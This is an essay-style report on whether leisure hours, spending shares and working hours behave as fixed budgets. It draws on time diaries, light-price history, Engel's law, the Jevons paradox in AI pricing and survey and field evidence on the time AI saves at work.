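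Total leisure has been steadier in this century. In *What Are We Not Doing When We're Online*, Wallsten (2013) calculated from American time diaries that people had 295 minutes of leisure a day in 2003 and 304 in 2011. The Bureau's figure for 2025 is 310, but it includes travel to leisure activities, which Wallsten counted separately. PPC Land (2026), a news site for advertisers, reports that this travel took 11 minutes, which leaves about 299. Total leisure changed little over the 22 years in which smartphones and streaming arrived, while television fell from about 170 minutes in 2011 to 157 in 2025. If there is a stable budget, it covers leisure as a whole and not any one medium.

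An aging population has helped keep that average up, so leisure has probably fallen a little at any given age. Americans aged 65 and over watch 4.3 hours of television a day, while those aged 35 to 44 watch less than 1.8 hours.

The pattern is similar in Britain. The communications regulator, Ofcom, reports that people there watched 4 hours and 30 minutes of video a day at home in 2024 (*Tuning into YouTube*, 2025) and 4 hours and 27 minutes in 2025 (*Media Nations UK 2026*, 2026). Since 2022, daily viewing has risen by 33 minutes among people aged 75 and over and fallen in most other age groups, according to the trade publication VideoWeek (2026).

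### More than one screen at a time

In time-use diaries, Americans reported spending about 13 minutes a day of leisure time on computers, excluding games, in both 2011 and 2025. This is hard to reconcile with how much people use their phones. British adults spend four and a half hours a day online, ten minutes more than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Britons watch YouTube for 51 minutes a day, regulator Ofcom says* (2025).

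Much of the gap comes from the diary's rules. Coders classify an activity by what it is, not by device, so watching a film on a phone counts as television. The diaries also leave out anything people do alongside their main activity, such as scrolling while watching a drama.

Market researchers count overlapping media use more than once. Under the rule in EMARKETER's *US Adults Will Spend 12:55 a Day With Media in 2026* (2025), an hour on the phone in front of the television counts as one hour for the phone and another for the television. Cramer-Flood (2026), in *US Time Spent With Media H2 2026 Update*, forecasts a record 13 hours and 26 minutes of media a day for American adults in 2026. Without double counting, this would leave an hour and a half for everything else they do awake, since Americans sleep for about nine hours.

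A total built like this can keep growing after people have run out of hours, because they can add another screen to time they were already spending. It measures exposure and overstates attention. TVision, a media measurement company cited by PPC Land, found that people are exposed to about 24 minutes of advertising a day and are attentive for nine of them. So the record total is not evidence against Simon, since such totals can set records even when attention is limited. The diaries are a better guide to whether hours are fixed, although they miss a real change in how people watch.

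### What online leisure displaced

If total leisure is a fixed budget, each minute of leisure online should replace a minute of some other leisure. Wallsten tested this with about 124,000 diaries from 2003 to 2011. For each type of activity, he estimated how many fewer minutes people reported for every extra minute of leisure on a computer. He compared people of the same age, income, education and occupation and allowed for the day of the week. These are some of his results:

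| Minutes lost per minute online | Everyone | Ages 15 to 19 | Ages 35 to 39 | Age 70 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other leisure | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Work | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Education | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Household activities | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Personal care, which is mostly sleep, accounted for another 0.12 minutes and travel for 0.10. About half of the lost leisure was television and video. The losses across all activities add up to roughly one minute, as they must in a 24-hour day.

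By these estimates, more than 70% of online leisure time replaced activities other than leisure, which contradicts the idea of a strictly fixed budget for leisure time. People seem to have taken the time from whatever filled their day, such as schoolwork for teenagers, work for people in their thirties, and other leisure for people over 70.

The estimates are correlations, and other factors probably explain some of them. Chris Forman, a business professor who commented on the paper, pointed out that the diaries come from different people each year, so they can't show what happened when a given person started going online more. For example, a cold that keeps someone home makes them both work less and browse more that day. Wallsten could control for whether people had jobs, but not for why a worker was at home.

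These diaries record only one activity at a time, so if people give up less than a minute of other leisure for each minute of browsing, the rest must come from activities other than leisure. In an earlier version, Wallsten suggested that the gap arises because people do some of their browsing during other leisure, but that can't be the whole explanation.

These results are compatible with the flat total. The average American spent only 13 minutes a day on leisure computer use in 2011, because most people reported none on a given day. If 71% of that time came from outside leisure, it added about nine minutes to a five-hour total. But people who did go online for leisure on a given day spent about 100 minutes there, a third of the usual leisure total. A budget can therefore look stable on average even if it doesn't hold for the people who take up a new activity.

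### Faster turnover of popular topics

With viewing hours roughly steady and far more to look at, people might spread their attention over more topics at once or spend less time on each. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) found evidence that topics hold attention for less time in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*. From a collection of about 43 billion tweets, they listed the world's 50 most used hashtags for every hour they had recorded. A hashtag stayed on the list for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Since the list always has 50 places, new entries must have arrived about 47% faster.

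Their main measure is the relative gain, the growth in a topic's use from one day to the next as a fraction of the first day's use. A hashtag that goes from 1,000 uses to 3,000 has a relative gain of 2. They defined losses in the same way, and because both measures are ratios, they could compare systems of very different sizes. Gains became steeper over time on Twitter, and also in a century of phrases from Google Books, forty years of American cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments. The average height of a topic's peak hardly changed. Wikipedia traffic and citations of physics papers showed almost no acceleration, perhaps because people consult these for knowledge and not to see what is popular.

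To explain the pattern, they modeled topics as species competing for attention as their food supply. A new topic grows because people imitate each other, then fades as they get bored with it and other topics take its place. For a single topic with no rivals, the peak in this model is proportional to r_p / r_c, the rate at which people produce content about it divided by the rate at which they consume it. Doubling both rates leaves the peak unchanged but makes the topic rise and fade twice as fast. The topic then gets half as much content over its whole life, so Simon's arithmetic applies to topics too, with the loss coming from their shorter lives.

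The data fit the model well, but this doesn't prove that attention is limited, because the researchers built that limit into the model. They counted posts, searches and tickets, but didn't measure how many hours people spent. Weekly tweets with top hashtags rose from two million to four million over the same three years, so the time people gave to Twitter may have changed too. The study also doesn't show that people concentrate less. In a press release carried by the Bernstein Network, the researchers said their data support only a narrowing of the collective attention span.

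### AI music on Deezer

AI has since increased the supply of music very quickly. The French streaming service Deezer has run a detector for fully AI-generated tracks since the beginning of 2025, when it received about 10,000 such tracks a day. The figures in the table come from Deezer, as reported in Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, and Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). The October data come from Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, on Deezer's news site.

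| | AI tracks per day | Share of uploads | Share of streams | Fraudulent share of AI streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% | up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1 to 3% | up to 85% (for 2025) |
| Spring 2026 | | 44% | under 3% | a majority |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1 to 3% | up to 85% (for 2025) |

Across Deezer's whole catalog, 8% of streams are fraudulent. Fraud pays because most services divide royalties in proportion to streams, and a bot's play counts as much as a person's unless the service catches it. Uploaders who use bots therefore need no listeners, and cheaply made songs can flood a service even if nobody wants them. Deezer withholds royalties for the fake plays it detects. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reports that in July 2026 Deezer also began to delete AI tracks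 used for fraud and those that nobody has played for six months.

If fraud was at the top of Deezer's range, human listening to AI tracks was about 0.15% of all streams in November 2025 and between 0.15% and 0.45% on the January figures. It may have stayed flat or tripled, but either way it is tiny compared with AI's share of uploads. When half of new tracks are AI-made, there are twice as many as human musicians alone would have provided, so average attention per new track should fall by about half. Yet human musicians have lost well under 1% of genuine listening on Deezer. Nearly all of the fall in the average comes from adding songs that hardly anyone plays, which is close to the first case in the million-hours example.

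Deezer is a biased test, though, because it keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so users are unlikely to come across them. Comparing uploads with streams also makes AI music look less popular than it is, because uploads are one day's new songs while streams cover decades of recordings. Most new songs by unknown artists would do badly on that comparison.

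AI music's small share of streams doesn't seem to be due to listeners hearing the difference. In a survey that Ipsos ran for Deezer in 2025, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from a real one in a blind test. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that more than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, and that nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track among hundreds is consistent with a share of streams around 1%, but the finding suggests that AI songs spread more widely on services that recommend them. Deezer licenses its detector to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

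### A limit on hours and a contest for them

A limit on total viewing time doesn't determine how people divide it, so even an exact forecast of the total wouldn't predict which services gain or lose viewing. British viewing at home changed by only three minutes a day between 2024 and 2025, but broadcasters' share of it fell from 56% to 53%, while YouTube's share rose. Ofcom reports that home viewing of YouTube rose from 33 minutes a day in 2022 to 41 in 2025, and the part watched on television sets rose from 9 minutes to 19.

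Deezer's numbers show what happened to AI songs that strangers uploaded in bulk to a service that declined to promote them, so they can't support a general rule that AI content fails to win attention. If a large platform put AI songs into everyone's default playlist, people would have the same limited hours for listening, but AI songs' share of those hours could be very different.

### Chatbots and companions

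A chatbot avoids the problem of oversupply because it writes only when a person asks, and that person usually reads at least some of the answer. EMARKETER's *Generative AI is the fastest-growing screen time activity* forecasts that the average American adult will spend 16 minutes a day with AI chatbots in 2026, and that users will spend more than 30. Chatbot use is the smallest and fastest growing of the media activities the firm tracks. The diaries, which count only the main activity, give games 24 minutes a day and reading for pleasure 16.

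Chatbot use is concentrated in part of the population. In February 2026, 24% of American adults used a chatbot every day, including 34% of those aged 30 to 49 and 7% of those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026). Much of this use isn't leisure. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 42% of adults said they use chatbots to look for information and 38% of workers use them for their jobs, while about one in ten adults use them for emotional support. Chatbot use at work can replace other work rather than leisure, as when a worker spends half an hour with a chatbot instead of an hour in a spreadsheet.

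There are only hints about what time spent on generative AI replaces. Time on desktop and laptop computers is growing again after falling for 15 years, and EMARKETER attributes the growth entirely to generative AI. This suggests that at least some of the AI time came from phones, television or life offline. But the Comscore households that adopted ChatGPT gave a smaller share of their browsing to search engines and news, so some of it replaced other browsing.

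Companion chatbots are the clearest case of AI holding people's attention for a long time. Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026* reports that 25% of South Korean teenagers spend an average of 2 hours and 45 minutes a day on a chatbot called zeta. Even if the other 75% never open it, the average across all South Korean teenagers is about 41 minutes a day, as long as the average person in Britain spends watching YouTube at home. Teenagers may have the app open while doing other things, so the reported time may overstate their attention, but even half of the 2 hours and 45 minutes would be a large share of the day.

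Americans aged 15 to 24 have just over five hours of leisure a day, so 2 hours and 45 minutes on zeta would take more than half of it. Some of that time probably comes from activities other than leisure. In Wallsten's diaries, each minute that teenagers spent online was associated with 0.30 fewer minutes of education and 0.39 fewer minutes of other leisure. At those rates, a heavy zeta user would spend about 49 fewer minutes a day on education and 64 fewer on other leisure. The rates come from American teenagers of the 2000s, most of whom spent far less time online, so the split could easily be different for zeta. For instance, a user who chats late into the night would lose more sleep per minute online than those teenagers did.

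## Spending shares: light, food, travel and media

Incomes grow and the day doesn't, so researchers who look for budgets in money look for a stable share of income and not a stable sum. The arithmetic is the same as for hours, with a price in place of the time cost. A household that gives a share s of its income Y to something with price p can buy

q = s × Y / p

If a household earns $50,000 and spends 1% of it on a good, it spends $500. At $5 a unit it buys 100 units, and if the price halves it buys 200. As long as the share stays at 1%, the household buys enough extra units to offset any fall in price, so it still spends $500.

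A constant share requires the elasticity of demand e to be 1, as a fixed time budget does. It also requires an income elasticity of 1, meaning a household whose income rises by one percent buys one percent more. Light seemed for a long time to meet both conditions, but food doesn't.

### Three centuries of light

People buy candles, gas or electricity and use a lamp to turn them into light, so historians work out the price of light per lumen-hour from the price of the fuel and the efficiency of the lamp. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* describes this method. A candle gives off about 13 lumens and an old 60-watt bulb about 800. In Britain in the 1300s, a million lumen-hours cost around £34,000 in the money of 2000, and by 2023 they cost £2.15, according to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, which draws on the energy historians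 Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson.

Tsao, Waide and Saunders (2008), in *The World's Appetite for Light*, combined Fouquet and Pearson's British estimates with figures for other countries between 1993 and 2006. They found that light per person was close to proportional to income divided by the price of light, as a constant share implies, and put the share at 0.72% of output. The pattern holds from tallow candles to fluorescent tubes. The table below gives their British figures per person, in 2005 dollars. The last column is the share, calculated as the amount of light multiplied by its price and divided by income.

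| Year | Main source of light | Lumen-hours a year | Price per million | Income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | Candles | 580 | $29,253 | $1,863 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | Candles and oil | 2,740 | $14,846 | $2,414 | 1.7% |
| 1850 | Gas and kerosene | 12,880 | $1,386 | $3,472 | 0.5% |
| 1900 | Gas and kerosene | 267,280 | $520 | $6,693 | 2.1% |
| 1950 | Incandescent bulbs | 4,990,000 | $20.90 | $10,340 | 1.0% |
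| 2000 | Several electric types | 46,400,000 | $2.10 | $30,037 | 0.3% |

The amount of light grew 80,000-fold over the three centuries, while the share spent on it stayed between 0.3% and 2.1%. The rule that this share is constant does impressively well for something so simple, but the highest share is still more than six times the lowest. A threefold error is hard to see on a graph where consumption spans a 230,000-fold range. If the income elasticity was 1, the British figures imply a price elasticity of about 0.9 for the whole period and only about 0.66 for the twentieth century. The older estimates are rough, especially around 1900, when lamps were changing quickly, so the twentieth-century figure could be too low.

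Tsao and colleagues also fitted a looser formula, which gave an income elasticity of 1.08 and a price elasticity of 0.90. They judged the difference from 1 too small to matter, given the quality of the data, but it does matter for a large price change. At a price elasticity of 0.90, if the price of light falls to a tenth, people use about eight times as much and spend about a fifth less on it.

The constant share was discouraging for energy policy because it implied that more efficient lamps would not save electricity. Most of the cost of light is electricity, so if people spend a fixed share of income on light, the electricity they use for it depends on their incomes and the price of power. Tsao and colleagues projected that the world would use about 7,100 terawatt-hours for lighting in 2050, up from 2,700 in 2005, whether people kept the lamps of 2005 or switched to LEDs three times as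 efficient. Intagliata's *Lower Cost Lighting May Not Lower Cost* reported this warning to a general audience.

### What happened when LEDs arrived

Their data end in 2006, before LEDs reached most homes. In surveys by the US Energy Information Administration, the share of American homes lit mainly by LEDs rose from 4% in 2015 to 47% in 2020, and the agency's estimate of the electricity used for home lighting fell by roughly half. Commercial buildings had already cut their lighting electricity by nearly half between 2003 and 2012 with more efficient lamps. Incomes grew over these years and the real price of electricity changed little, so the share of income that Americans spent on light must have dropped a good deal. The rule failed to predict how much energy better lamps would save, which is what its proponents had recommended it for.

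The agency estimates lighting use from a model of each home, not from a meter on the lamps, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Some of the gain also went into outdoor lighting. Satellites recorded the artificially lit area of the Earth growing by about 2% a year from 2012 to 2016. In Britain, light may not have become much cheaper after 2000. Its price had fallen 12,000-fold by 2000 and 16,000-fold by 2023, a drop of only a quarter in 23 years if both calculations start from the same price. Higher electricity prices seem to have offset most of the savings from more efficient lamps, so British households had little reason to use much more light.

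The most likely explanation for the American result is saturation, since an LED usually replaces a bulb in a room that was already bright enough. Tsao and colleagues saw no sign of saturation in their data but thought it possible, because modern offices and living rooms already had about 500 lumens per square meter, enough for most tasks. They also noted that many countries had begun to limit the power used for lighting in buildings.

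### Food and Engel's law

In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel studied the budgets of Belgian working families. Families on poor relief spent about 71% of their money on food, and the most comfortable group about 62%. Engel's law, that the share spent on food falls as income rises, has held up in nearly every country and period since. Americans spent about 17% of their disposable income on food in 1960 and about 11% in 2023, according to the US Department of Agriculture.

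Richer families spend more on food because they buy better cuts and eat out more, but their food spending grows more slowly than their income. Suppose a family with an income of $10,000 spends half of it on food, and the income elasticity of its food spending is 0.5. If its income quadruples, its food spending doubles to $10,000, a quarter of its income. In the United States, the fall in food's share came entirely from groceries, while the restaurant share rose.

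Engel's law is a better guide for forecasters than the constant share of spending on light. Food's share of spending keeps changing, but it reliably falls as incomes rise, for the obvious reason that people can eat only so much.

### Travel and media

Under Zahavi's travel money budget, households with cars spend a steady share of their income on travel, and households without cars spend a smaller one. Later comparisons between countries broadly support this. Schafer and David Victor found that the share rises as a country acquires cars, then levels off between 10 and 15%.

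Within one country, the evidence for a stable share is more mixed. In the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, transport fell only modestly, from about 20% of household spending in 1984 to 17% in 2023. But the poorest fifth of American households spend around 30% of their after-tax income on transport, and the richest fifth around 12%. Some of the poorest are students or retired people living on savings, which exaggerates the gap.

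Fuel prices provide a sharper test of whether people keep travel at a fixed share of their spending. If they do, they should spend what they save on fuel on more driving or a bigger car. Between 2012 and 2016, when oil prices collapsed, fuel fell from about 5.4% of American household spending to 3.3%, and transport as a whole fell from about 17.5% to 15.8%, so households moved only about a fifth of the saving into other transport. Over a few years, then, travel spending behaves like ordinary demand, and its long-run steadiness probably reflects how slowly people change their cars and homes.

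For media, the American communication scholar Maxwell McCombs named the idea the principle of relative constancy in 1972. He found that between 1929 and 1968 Americans put a steady share of their consumer spending, about 3%, into media such as newspapers, magazines, films and broadcasting equipment. Television arrived in the middle of that period, and the money for sets seemed to come largely from cinema tickets. The principle implied that each new medium could grow only at the expense of the old ones.

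It began to fail soon afterward. In 1986 the economist William Wood reported that the share was stable over the long run but not within shorter periods. In 1991 he and Sharon O'Hare found that it had risen during the 1980s, as households added video recorders and cable subscriptions without cutting other media spending to match. Viewing hours are limited, but a family can pay more for the same evening in front of the television. Newer data are weak evidence of a similar rise. The Bank of America Institute reported that subscription spending by the bank's customers grew faster than their total card spending in the year to July 2026, and that entertainment drove most of the growth. But some of these subscriptions probably replaced discs, game cartridges and tickets that customers used to buy one at a time.

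### Jevons and coal

The best-known argument about efficiency and total use comes from *The Coal Question* (1865), in which the English economist William Stanley Jevons worried that Britain would run out of cheap coal. He argued that better engines would increase coal use, contrary to those who expected them to stretch the supply. James Watt's steam engine had cut the coal needed for a given amount of work, yet Britain had gone on to burn far more coal because steam power paid for itself in many places where it had been too expensive. Jevons reported that in the Scottish iron industry, coal use per ton of iron fell to less than a third between 1830 and 1863, while total coal use rose tenfold.

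Those two numbers mean that Scottish iron output grew more than thirtyfold. If cheaper smelting had been the only cause, the elasticity would be about 3. But railway building in those decades would have raised demand for iron anyway, and Scottish ironmasters also took sales from producers elsewhere. A rise in total use after an efficiency improvement doesn't show that the improvement caused it.

Greater efficiency raises total use of a resource only under fairly demanding conditions. Producers have to pass the saving on to buyers, which usually takes competition. Demand for the product has to be far from saturated, so that a lower price brings in new uses. And the resource has to be a large part of the product's cost. If coal makes up 20% of the cost of a yard of cloth, an engine that halves the coal per yard makes cloth 10% cheaper, and the mill will burn more coal than before only if that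 price cut more than doubles its sales. Coal was most of the cost of pumping water out of a mine, so halving the coal nearly halved the price, and a demand elasticity a little above 1 was enough to raise total coal use. Economists now call such a rise the Jevons paradox. Lighting had an elasticity just below 1 for most of its history, so better lamps left the energy used for lighting roughly unchanged, and its growth came from rising incomes.

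### AI prices and AI spending

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Token prices alone are a poor measure of what AI costs, because models keep improving, so Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The decline is steepest when a capability is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to under fivefold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall each year.

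Spending on AI has risen anyway. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, asked US executives and found that firms spent $1,358 per employee in 2025 and planned to spend $2,068 in 2026. The planned spending comes to about $280 billion, a little under 1% of American output, which is similar to the share people long spent on light. Far fewer households pay for AI. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* cites a PNC Bank figure of about 2% of US households, up 155% in a year. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that AI spending by businesses on Ramp, a corporate card company, grew 29-fold between January 2025 and November 2026, and that revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

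When the price falls by a factor of 13, spending changes by a factor of 13^(e−1), so we can calculate e from the growth in spending. The results below assume that the price of capability is the right price to use and that nothing else changed.

| Measure | Growth in a year | Implied e |
|---|---|---|
| US firms' AI spending per employee (2026 is planned) | 1.5-fold | 1.2 |
| US households paying for AI, at the same fee each | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
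| Businesses on Ramp | about 6-fold | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's revenue | 13.6-fold | 2.0 |

Every figure is above 1, which would make AI a case of the Jevons paradox. Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has described it that way. But the figures are close to useless as forecasts, mainly because so many buyers are new. A firm may buy AI for the first time because its software supplier added it or a competitor has it, and it would have started at last year's price too. The first row's elasticity drops to 1 if firms would have raised their spending by half without a price cut, and to 0.9 if they would have doubled it. The share of businesses on Ramp that pay for AI also can't double again, because it had already reached 50.4% by spring 2026, according to Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026).

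The averages also depend on a small number of heavy buyers. More than half of the firms that Barrero and colleagues surveyed expected to spend at most $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. Those sums include hardware, training and IT support, whose prices haven't fallen 13-fold.

It also isn't clear that buyers experienced a 13-fold price cut. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the price of GPT-4-level models had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, yet customers on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, paid about the same per token throughout 2025. As old models became cheap, developers moved to better ones at the old price. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, adds that the cost of running the most advanced models on benchmarks has been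 rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because they are larger and reason for longer. The price went up for customers who always buy the best model, so an elasticity calculated from a falling price doesn't apply to them.

Price differences between sellers offer a cleaner test. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that offered the same open-source model on the same day at different prices, and found that a 1% lower price brought 1.11% more tokens. Much of that increase came from customers switching between sellers, and OpenRouter's software steers requests toward cheaper ones. Demand for AI as a whole should respond less, so they concluded that a Jevons effect was unlikely in the short run, but did not rule one out in the long run. When OpenAI cut the prices of two models from July 27 to August 14, 2026, daily use rose 5.6-fold for one and 13.8-fold for the other. Most of the share they gained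 also came from rival companies, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*.

Commentators who apply the idea to the whole market have reached widely different elasticities. In late November 2026, Tunguz put the elasticity at 6.8 on OpenRouter and 4.3 on Ramp. His Ramp figure compares an 11.1-fold rise in tokens with a 43% fall in price, but spending rose only 4.7-fold, which implies a price fall of 58% and an elasticity of 2.8. Three days later, Kedrosky (2026) wrote in *Chart of the Day* that spending on OpenRouter had gone flat and that the elasticity was heading toward zero, but flat spending while prices fall means an elasticity of about 1, the constant-share case.

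Computing power is the closer equivalent of Jevons's coal, and the signs are stronger there. Token prices fell in 2026 while rents for AI chips rose, according to Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. Tunguz reports that rents rose 48% in a year. Each token needs less computing, yet buyers are competing harder for the chips. Some of that demand comes from companies training new models with investors' money, which is weak evidence of how customers respond to a lower price.

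Dubach suggests that spending might flatten because companies set budgets annually. If a bank has approved $2 million for AI contract review and its supplier cuts prices tenfold, the bank can review ten times as many contracts, but the manager would struggle to persuade the finance department that a cheaper product deserves a bigger budget. The elasticity would then be 1, though this might last only until the next budget round. Dubach's counterargument is that nearly free tokens change what people build, such as agents that call a model hundreds of times for one task. The bank would then be paying for work it hadn't previously bought, and the extra money would have to come from elsewhere in its budget, such as wages.

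## Paid work: shorter weeks, steady weeks and the time AI saves

Firms buy AI largely to save paid hours. When staff finish the same work sooner, a firm can let them go home early or take longer breaks, give them more work, or employ fewer people. If the working week is a behavioral budget, we should expect few employees to go home early.

### A century and a half of shorter weeks

*The times they are not changin'* (Michael Huberman and Chris Minns, 2007) traces working hours in Europe, North America and Australia from 1870 to 2000. In most of these countries, full-time production workers worked more than 60 hours a week in 1870 and around 40 by 2000. They also gained holidays, so the working year shrank even more, from around 3,000 hours to well under 2,000.

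The choice of starting date matters because the decline in working hours since 1870 probably began from an unusually long week. The economic historian Whaples warns that estimates for the period before the mid-1800s are very imprecise, because most Americans farmed, usually for themselves, and had no reason to record their hours. A reconstruction for the seventeenth-century Chesapeake, based on the crops raised per worker, gives eight to ten hours of hard labor a day for at least half the year, plus about three hours of other tasks. Hans-Joachim Voth concluded from court witnesses' accounts that Londoners worked much longer years in 1800 than in the 1750s.

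Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, found that hours worked fall by a little less than 0.5% a year across countries. At that rate, hours halve in about 150 years, and a 40-hour week gets about eleven minutes shorter each year. That is much too slow to reach the 15-hour week that Keynes forecast for 2030. The postwar United States is an exception, since hours there showed no trend. An economist who looked only at those decades would have concluded that the working week was a fixed budget.

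They attribute the decline to two opposing effects of higher hourly pay. It makes an hour off more expensive, but it also lets people afford more time off, and the second effect has been slightly stronger. If output per hour grows by 2% a year, a typical long-run rate for rich countries, and hours fall by 0.45% a year, workers take between a fifth and a quarter of the gain as time off. In the formula H = t × q, this makes the elasticity e about 0.78. If AI made everyone 3% more productive and the old pattern held, a 40-hour week would eventually shorten by about 16 minutes.

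Hours per job are a poor guide to hours per person. Ramey and Francis calculated in *A Century of Work and Leisure* (2009) that weekly hours per American worker fell by almost 16 over the twentieth century, while hours per person of working age fell by only five or six. Among people aged 25 to 54, men's shorter weeks were offset by more women taking jobs, so the average person in this group worked as many paid hours at the end of the century as in 1900. The whole decline per person came from people under 25 or over 54, and school took up most of the time that the young gained. By their estimate, leisure per person rose by only four or five hours a week over the century.

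Law and bargaining help determine when hours fall. The US Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 made employers pay time and a half beyond 44 hours a week. The threshold fell to 40 in 1940 and has stayed there. In West Germany, the metalworkers' union won a 35-hour week in steps between 1985 and 1995. Hours under such rules stay level for years and then drop for everyone at once. An employee who gets 3% faster gains 72 minutes in a 40-hour week but usually can't switch to a 38.8-hour contract.

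Paid hours per job follow a stable trend over generations, but over the few years that studies of AI cover, they can look like a fixed budget.

### What workers mean by a saved hour

Most estimates of the time AI saves come from asking people to imagine a week without it. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* draws on a survey that asked people who had used generative AI at work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. In November 2024, 20.5% said four or more hours and 20.1% said three. The average saving was 5.4% of users' work hours.

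This question measures the fall in t multiplied by the new, larger q, so people can report large savings every week while working the same hours as before. Suppose a lawyer used to draft four contracts in a 40-hour week, at ten hours each. With AI, each contract takes eight hours (t), and the lawyer now drafts five (q). Those five would have taken 50 hours without AI, so the lawyer can accurately report saving ten hours while still working 40.

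The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) used a similar question. Among people who had used AI at work in the past week, a quarter said it saved them less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours and 15% said three to four. These are weekly totals, but they are easy to misread as savings per task. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026), for example, described them as a cut of one to two hours in the time people need to complete their assignments.

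The savings are also very uneven. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers, in the summer of 2026. About 45% of workers used AI for their jobs at least once a month, and a third said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who reported saving eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If that group saves an average of ten hours each, the average across all workers is a little under 1.8 hours, or roughly 4% of a 40-hour week.

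Three quarters of workers in information technology said they saved at least an hour a week, compared with a fifth in hospitality. So did 59% of people with a graduate degree and 20% of those whose education ended at high school. The respondents came from online panels, not a random sample, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the Census Bureau's. Even so, the average saving of 4% is clearly not typical. Two thirds of workers save nothing or less than an hour a week, and about one in eleven saves a full working day.

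### Denmark: the same hours with more tasks

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) matches Danish workers' survey answers to official records of their pay and hours. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the survey in late 2024. They worked in 11 occupations in which chatbots can readily help, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development.

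Users estimated that chatbots saved them about 3% of their hours, or roughly an hour of the standard 37-hour Danish week. The figure ranged from 6.8% for marketing staff whose employers encouraged chatbot use to 0.6% for teachers whose schools did not. Asked what they did with the time, 85% of users said they moved on to other tasks, and about 30% said they spent more time on the tasks that had become faster. Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI, such as detecting homework that a chatbot wrote. In comments carried by Futurism, Humlum said the important question was whether the task people turn to next is productive.

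The two researchers then compared users with nonusers in the same occupations, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar nonusers, but they had already earned more before the release, and the gap did not widen afterward. The estimated changes in recorded hours were also close to zero, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

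If users had taken all the time they saved as free time, their hours would have fallen by about 3%, and the researchers would have noticed. If they had taken only a tenth of it, the fall would have been 0.3%, far too small to detect. The result is therefore inconsistent with users taking all the saved time off, but it can't distinguish a fixed week from one that is a few minutes shorter. The absence of any effect among heavy users is stronger evidence, because some of them reported saving more than an hour a day, or over 13% of a 37-hour week, and a shorter week should have been easier to see in their records.

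The records come from employers' reports to the tax authorities. A salaried employee who leaves at three on a Friday, or reads the news for half an hour after lunch, probably still appears with 37 hours. The records are therefore good evidence that contracts and pay did not change, but weaker evidence of how hard people worked.

An employer could also use the time saved to employ fewer people, so that each remaining job kept its 37 hours while total hours fell. Humlum and Vestergaard found no sign of this by the end of 2024. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed by no more than 2% relative to other workplaces. Young people's employment fell in several of the 11 occupations, but no faster where employers had adopted chatbots. Workers rarely gained in pay either, since 97.7% of users said chatbots had made no difference to their earnings.

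### An experiment with email and meetings

Office software can log when people use it, so researchers don't have to rely on workers' memory. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used such logs in a field experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 firms. The firms gave Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to a random selection of these workers. Unlike most studies based on software logs, this one had a randomly chosen comparison group, though most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

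The table shows hours per week. The third column averages over everyone who received access, whether or not they used it, and the last is the estimated effect on regular users.

| | Before | Change with access | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, total | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Email outside regular hours | 2.19 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.18 | +1.44 | +3.96 |
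| Video meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 | +0.19 |
| Writing in Word | 1.63 | +0.11 | +0.24 |

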